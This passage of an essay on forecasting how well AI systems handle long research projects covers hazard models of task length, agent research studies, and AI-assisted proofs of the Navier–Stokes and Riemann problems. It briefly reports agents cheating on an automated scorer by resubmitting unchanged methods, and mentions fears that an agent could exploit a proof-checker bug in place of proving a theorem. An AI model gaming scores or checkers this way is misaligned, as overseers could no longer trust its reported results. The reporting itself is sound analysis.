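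Zhao looked for an answer in METR's repeated runs. If two runs of the same task usually end the same way, differences between tasks explain much of the slow decline, and less of it can be attributed to a falling hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest AI systems in METR's original data, the results suggested that the hazard rises during a task. The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, because in the newer data it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. It also depends on the assumption that a longer task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one, which can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at more than one length.

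The evidence that people cope better with long tasks has a similar weakness. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. The correct figure strengthens his point.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but the data also combine people of different ability, which alone would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

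### One task at many lengths

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single task in an experiment. They gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The instructions supplied all the necessary knowledge and the complete plan, so the experiment tested only whether the model could keep carrying out the plan.

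All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the models tested over many turns, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

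To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of each model's earlier answers. Some models did slightly worse late in the task even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, which suggests that a long record itself reduces accuracy. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models handled long records better, but their own mistakes still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering maintained their accuracy even when all of their earlier answers were wrong.

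Reasoning also increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even very large models managed no more than six without reasoning, but with it the number rose to 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, the fivefold difference between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per addition. These models are from 2025, and their successors would probably score higher.

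Keeping a running sum is far simpler than research, so a system that loses track of the total will probably struggle with a long analysis. Success is weaker evidence, because a system that can do 2,000 additions may still choose the wrong analysis. Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. They caution that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective.

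### Repairing errors and remembering decisions

In the simple chain of steps, one mistake ruins the project, but when an agent can repair its mistakes, finding them can matter as much as avoiding them. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Asking a model to check its work is not enough to achieve this. Sinha and colleagues told models to recalculate the whole running total before each new addition. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up the limited space they had for text, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than without the checks. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

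Models did better when they could see only their most recent turns, because they saw fewer of their old mistakes. Hiding earlier turns works for a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. It would fail in a research project where the reason for excluding samples in the first week determines which analysis is valid in the tenth. A research agent needs to keep its decisions and discard its errors, and it can't do that reliably unless it can tell them apart.

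### Splitting the work

Suppose a project ten times as long as the horizon splits into ten equal parts. An agent has a 50% chance of completing each part, so under a constant hazard the chance of completing all ten is 0.1%, whether one agent does every part or a different agent does each. If the hazard falls during a task, using different agents gives a lower chance of success than using one throughout, because each new agent starts again at the riskiest stage. With a Weibull k of 0.6, one agent working throughout has a 6% chance, while ten agents doing one part each have a 0.1% chance.

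Splitting the project helps a great deal if someone can check each part before the next begins, and the timing of checks can matter far more than the number of attempts. With a perfect checker and up to ten independent attempts at each part, the chance of completing the whole project is 99%. Each part needs two attempts on average, so the total work is about the same as two attempts at the whole project. Under the same constant hazard, ten attempts at the whole project with a check only at the end give a 1% chance.

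This approach is often hard to apply to research projects, because a poor choice of data may look acceptable until the final results make no sense. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made this kind of choice.

### Parallel attempts and imperfect checks

The 90% in the table also depends on the ten attempts being independent, and repeated attempts in METR's data appear not to be. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed those data and found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again for the same reason.

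An agent with a 21% success rate might have a 21% chance on every project, in which case ten attempts at a project would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Or it might always complete 21% of projects and never complete the others, in which case ten attempts at each would still succeed on only 21% of them. The real case is probably between these two. If the agent had a 50% chance on 40% of projects and no chance on the rest, ten attempts at each would produce at least one success on about 40% of all projects.

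Running many copies of a model in parallel has the same limitation. Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma3 model answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. The answers together used about as much text as step-by-step reasoning would have. Accuracy improved only slightly and stayed well below the accuracy with reasoning. Agents with different methods or training might fail on different projects, which would make additional attempts more useful.

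Imperfect checking limits the value of repeated attempts even when they are independent. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones, and that the agents stop at the first result it accepts. At a 21% success rate per attempt, the accepted result is correct 72% of the time. At the 0.1% success rate implied by a constant hazard, it is correct only 1% of the time. Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker accepts a result without raising the chance that the accepted result is correct.

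Large numbers of agents are therefore most useful in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof. In experimental science, the closest equivalent is often independent replication, which can take as long as the original experiment.

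## What happens when AI systems attempt research outside mathematics

A curve fitted to short tasks predicts the chance of success at any task length. Outside mathematics, few researchers have checked such predictions by giving AI systems research to do and having experts judge the results. Their studies are small, and most of the models they tested have since been replaced, but the results give some idea of where predictions from short tasks go wrong.

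### Research problems of a few hours

FrontierScience allows the simplest comparison, because the same models attempted both its olympiad questions and its research problems. GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 25% on the research problems, about a third of its score on the olympiad questions. Wang and colleagues had 45 scientists write the research problems, each with a marking scheme that gives credit for intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. GPT-5 marked the answers using these schemes. In a problem about a family of dyes, for example, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the usual synthesis gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the limits of the synthesis without that explanation.

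Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks. The logistic curve for that model gives a 53% chance of success on a four-hour task. But no model passed more than 25% of the research problems, which take a scientist about four hours or longer. The curve falls to 25% only for tasks of more than 30 hours, so length alone probably doesn't explain the low scores.

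Some of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues built the test. They discarded or rewrote research problems on which OpenAI's models scored well, so the remaining problems are harder than a random selection would be. The published set also has only 60 research problems, so a 25% score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 25%, but a real improvement between them could easily have gone undetected. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that a five-hour software horizon meant a 50% chance of solving a five-hour scientific problem would have been badly wrong.

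### One model, opposite results

In the summer of 2026, two groups of researchers gave longer projects to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and only one group's agents succeeded.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The first was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is working on data unlike those it was built for. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for running the model, plus rented processors for experiments. The original authors gave the two results a 2 ("reject") and a 1 ("strong reject") on a six-point scale modelled on conference reviews, but they praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting.

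A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may judge research better than they produce it, though they acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two bad ones.

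Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate of a paper's chance of earning at least a weak acceptance was 30%. At that rate, two papers would both be rejected about half the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. They are also consistent with METR's curve, whose formula gives Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, about a 10% chance of success on a task of three working months. The collaborators were much less accurate about how the agents would fail. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but the agents resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them.

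Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same weaknesses. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied mainly on artificial changes to data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for writing the paper. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released a newer version, Sol 6.2, by late November.

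The design may have made the agents look worse than they were. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led them to write up negative results when a person would have kept looking.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave their agents a measurable target. They chose ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and asked the agents to train them out of small language models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then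 scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it, and the agent started again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that scores 60% before training and 70% afterwards has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting a single easy benchmark.

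For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to unseen benchmarks. The agents therefore needed people to have already built several good measures of each failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, each with up to eight hours. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of rapid, repeated scoring than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

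Scoring an agent's work also creates an opportunity to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that optimized more strongly for its score might be harder to catch.

They limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. For research without such measures, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which would be worse than an obvious failure.

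Much of the work inside an AI company lies between these two kinds of project. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

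Those interventions fit OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. But they show that the agent often had human help on the tasks it completed successfully, and those tasks were much shorter than a few days. OpenAI reserves the term "automated AI researcher" for a more independent system that it hopes to build by March 2028.

### Choosing what to work on

People chose the research questions in all of this work. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Chen and colleagues found that agents did about as well with their own starting idea as with a human one, but the agents were choosing a method. People had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

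*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related skill, predicting scientific advances. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. Models had to predict whether a result would appear by a certain date, which approach would produce it and when it would become public. They also had to design an approach of their own. The main results cover events after each model's training data ended.

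GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it answered only 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is about chance and worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. Its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average. When it had to design an approach itself, its design scored 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what scientists had done.

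One of the real results was that certain drugs strengthen the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that this result would not appear by December 2025, then answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen the painkillers. It predicted that the real result would appear in November 2029, almost four years too late.

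These scores are weaker evidence of poor foresight than they seem. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on yes-or-no questions about events from before its training data ended than on questions about later events, even though it may have read about some of the earlier ones. The questions may therefore partly test whether a model can tell a very specific claim from a slightly altered one. Scientists can also choose a good project without predicting its exact result. CUSP does show that a model's skill at recognising plausible approaches is a poor guide to its skill at other kinds of scientific forecasting. Llama 3.3 was the worst of the six models at picking approaches but the best at predicting dates.

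AI systems may also concentrate on too few ideas. PreScience, a benchmark based on about 100,000 research papers, simulated 12 months of AI research. The simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period, according to the University of Chicago. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. The scores still rose, but the lack of variety could matter more in a field where nobody knows which approach will work.

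### Laboratory work and the question of credit

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on a long biology procedure. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is not a significant difference. Because only nine people finished, the results are compatible with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

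The models had done well on biology benchmarks, so the trial is a reason not to infer practical usefulness from short tests. It is weaker evidence about AI-led research, because the models were advising beginners and are now more than a year old.

In the biology laboratory Anthropic set up in 2026, Claude agents search databases and propose hypotheses, while human scientists do all the experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented one of the laboratory's first results in September and credited it to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for genes that make a type of enzyme called reverse transcriptase. They found more than 200,000 and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude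 model*. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to one of these genes that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic does not know what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results interesting but preliminary and notes that they do not demonstrate gene editing.

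Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that this information had helped train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported in October that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

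The dispute matters to forecasters mainly because it affects how strongly the finding demonstrates Claude's ability. If Claude had no help from Mestre's work, it reached a result that had taken specialists considerable effort, which is impressive even if they found it first. This would resemble the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the agents could not look up the answers. If Mestre's findings did reach the model, the search is much weaker evidence of ability. Outsiders can't yet tell which is true. Forecasters also can't derive a success rate from one striking find, because the rate would have to include the other 19 candidates.

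A second project went further with laboratory experiments. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures that scientists first found in rat cells in 1986 and whose function is unknown. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers searched 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria and in the viruses that infect them. They produced 15 of these proteins, and seven assembled into vault-like particles, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

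Outside experts disagreed on how much credit AI deserved. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas found the database search unsurprising, because earlier work had hinted at such proteins, and considered the laboratory confirmation the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from Anthropic's enormous resources. Neither the vault result nor the enzyme result had been peer reviewed when these reports appeared.

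Claude's results in drug design are easier to assess, because a laboratory can measure how well each molecule works. Inc. Russia summarised a report by Anthropic on projects with six organisations. At BigHat Biosciences, Claude suggested changes to two antibody fragments, and an automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 versions in ten weeks. Some bound to their targets more than ten times as strongly as the originals. At Divergence Labs, Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month, and three of them outperformed a standard allergy drug at one step in early tests. But Anthropic chose which cases to report, strong binding is only one of many things a drug needs, and most of the work has not reached human trials.

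### Clear scores and fast feedback

AI systems did best on projects with a score they could use while they worked, such as the score on a set of benchmarks or the binding strength of an antibody. Most of these projects also gave quick feedback, so it is hard to tell whether the score or the speed mattered more. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also got quick feedback, but it was written criticism, and they had no reliable measure of whether a revision had improved the research. BigHat's tests took far longer than the 30-minute training runs that Chen and colleagues used, and Claude still found better molecules. A trustworthy score may therefore matter more than speed, but these projects are too few and too different to be sure.

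When software checks a proof in mathematics, an AI system can use the result to guide another attempt. FrontierScience's detailed marking schemes do not provide this help, because the system never sees them and gets no marks back.

Agents failed more often when they had to judge for themselves whether a dataset was good enough, whether a negative result meant anything, or when to abandon a plan. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Two rejections out of two are compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere up to 78% (at the usual 95% confidence level), so the low grades and the record of what the agents did are better evidence than the count. The ten successes out of ten are less convincing than they look because the projects shared a research team, a method and almost the same agents. The standards for success also differed. Chen and colleagues counted any real improvement over an untrained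 model, while Kirgis and colleagues required a paper that a leading conference would accept.

The evidence on physical experiments is even more limited. It consists of one trial with nine completions and a few projects that a company chose to publicise. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about applying one success rate to a whole project. In the enzyme project, the agents took 21 hours to search the data and find a promising pattern, but working out what the enzyme system does will require an unknown number of experiments with no agreed way to score them.

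## Mathematics, from test problems to famous open problems

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to follow AI systems from short test problems to major results, because a proof needs no laboratory and software can now check one in hours. In July 2025 the best systems solved about one in twenty of the hardest benchmark problems. Sixteen months later, by late November 2026, AI systems had done much of the work on proofs for two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000.

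### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch later corrected errors across the benchmark and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

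Results on open problems were much weaker. Epoch also ran AI systems with a fixed budget on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best system solved two (3%). Unlike a benchmark problem, an open problem may have no solution within reach, and the conjecture may even be false. Some failed attempts might also have succeeded with more computing, so the success rate could rise with a larger budget.

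First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, fell between these two kinds of test. Leading experts contributed ten research problems, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, so grading was already becoming a bottleneck.

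In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. He conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. A disproof requires arrangements of points in which the number of such pairs grows clearly faster than that. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator" (*an openai model solved famous math*, 2026).

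In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's top model had that day found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* at the start of August and put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. When a model completes an idea from a recent paper, it has done less of the work than the problem's age suggests.

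### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity and f is an outside force such as stirring. The Millennium problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Clay's official statement has four versions, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D, which allow a smooth outside force, would show that they can break down.

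According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since late August, and they launched it on all six open problems. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

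Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from each group to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

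The researchers therefore decided where to concentrate the effort and how the groups should share ideas, but by OpenAI's account the agents did the mathematics. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (short pieces of text), out of about 300 billion for all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The executives' figure is at least several hundred times the $2,000 limit in August, and $6.5 million is over 3,000 times that limit.

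The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up without limit. For any flow, it is possible to rearrange the equation and calculate the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

As the speed becomes infinite, terms on the right-hand side do too, and normally the force would as well. The agents found a flow in which these terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. This establishes version C, and OpenAI reports that it has also established D. Whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force remains open.

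Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said the proof, if it held up, would be by a significant margin the most important an AI model had produced. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

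The rumours turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, called it a remarkable achievement. He noted that the arguments contained significant AI input, and that the pair had formalised them in Lean and released them far earlier than planned. The approach came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao explained in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026).

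Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that its model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method, but Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The pair had also kept drafts in Codex. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before its release, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports a firmer denial, in which OpenAI cited an internal investigation and said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training.

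Outsiders cannot settle this dispute or the one about Anthropic's enzyme system. But even if nothing else leaked, the rumour helped OpenAI by giving it reason to think that such problems could now be solved. In comments that Willison (2026) reproduced, Tao worried that researchers would stop sharing promising directions if a rumour could set off a massive AI effort to reach the result first. If they did, forecasters would also lose some of their best early evidence.

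On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, and because zero is a smooth force, it would also settle the official problem. But they did not release a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had checked the result, though Buckmaster and Alpöge are specialists with a good record.

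### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so most of these problems needed far less than the Navier–Stokes effort.

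OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

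About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expected some serious errors and worried about the results without Lean proofs. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this is weak evidence of the true error rate because experts had read only a small part of the collection.

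### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are spread out. These zeros are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that all of them have a real part of exactly 1/2, except for a set that mathematicians already understood. If he was right, the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

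One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. For x = 10^16, this would limit the error to roughly 10^14 (ignoring logarithmic factors), compared with roughly 10^8 under the full hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalised version for a wider family of functions. His timeline of the work begins on 6 October.

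Alpöge chose the approach. He started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a function that equals zero many times over at each of them, just as x³ equals zero three times over at x = 0. If the function has at most D zeros, counting repeats, and each point accounts for m of them, there can be at most D/m points, so a larger m gives a tighter limit. The argument is hard to adapt because repeated zeros are defined using calculus, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

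Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two different ideas could work together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum of length X, or 1,000 lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used.

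This division of credit is based on Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, which went public the day before he announced the proof, and he has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used. He also warned that his description of the parts in which Claude was the expert paraphrases a machine-written summary and might make no sense. Claude's contribution was clearly large, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much guidance it needed.

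The proof itself is much easier to check than the story of its discovery. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Every step of a Lean proof must pass a small program called the kernel. The next day the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its shared mathematics library, endorsed a certification of the proof. Volunteers had checked four things, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

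- The library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

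The remaining risk was that the kernel itself had a bug. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an agent would exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen any agent try this without being told to. His checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false result (assuming that set theory is sound), and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

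Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and this version passed the same kinds of checks. Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI and have not had a full independent review. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reported that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published six pages on the central mechanism on 2 December, leaving out most of the computational detail.

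Many reports, including MeteoWeb's, say that a written version of the proof is 250,000 pages long. Alpöge said on 23 November that this figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but cannot fully explain why. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

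### Years open are not hours of work

METR's time horizon depends on how long a skilled person takes to finish a task, and nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, so it should not be added to METR's chart as a 167-year task. A problem's age shows only how long people went without a solution, which depends on how many of them tried and whether the right tools existed. Anthropic's model found the counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture within a day. Some of the problems in OpenAI's October release may never have had a serious human attempt. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed.

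The time the AI systems spent is no better a measure. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. But METR does not count work as one long task if many people could divide it among themselves, and it is unclear how much of the agents' work depended on earlier steps. The Riemann proof took about six weeks, but Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since his student days. The length of a proof is not a guide to its difficulty either, since Sernau's team shortened this one by a factor of more than 200 in five days.

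Famous solutions are also a selected sample, as the number of failures shows.

| Run | Problems attempted | Problems with reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Erdős problems, best system | 68 | 2 |
| OpenAI, August | undisclosed | 10 |
| OpenAI, Millennium problems, September | 6 | 1 |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 |

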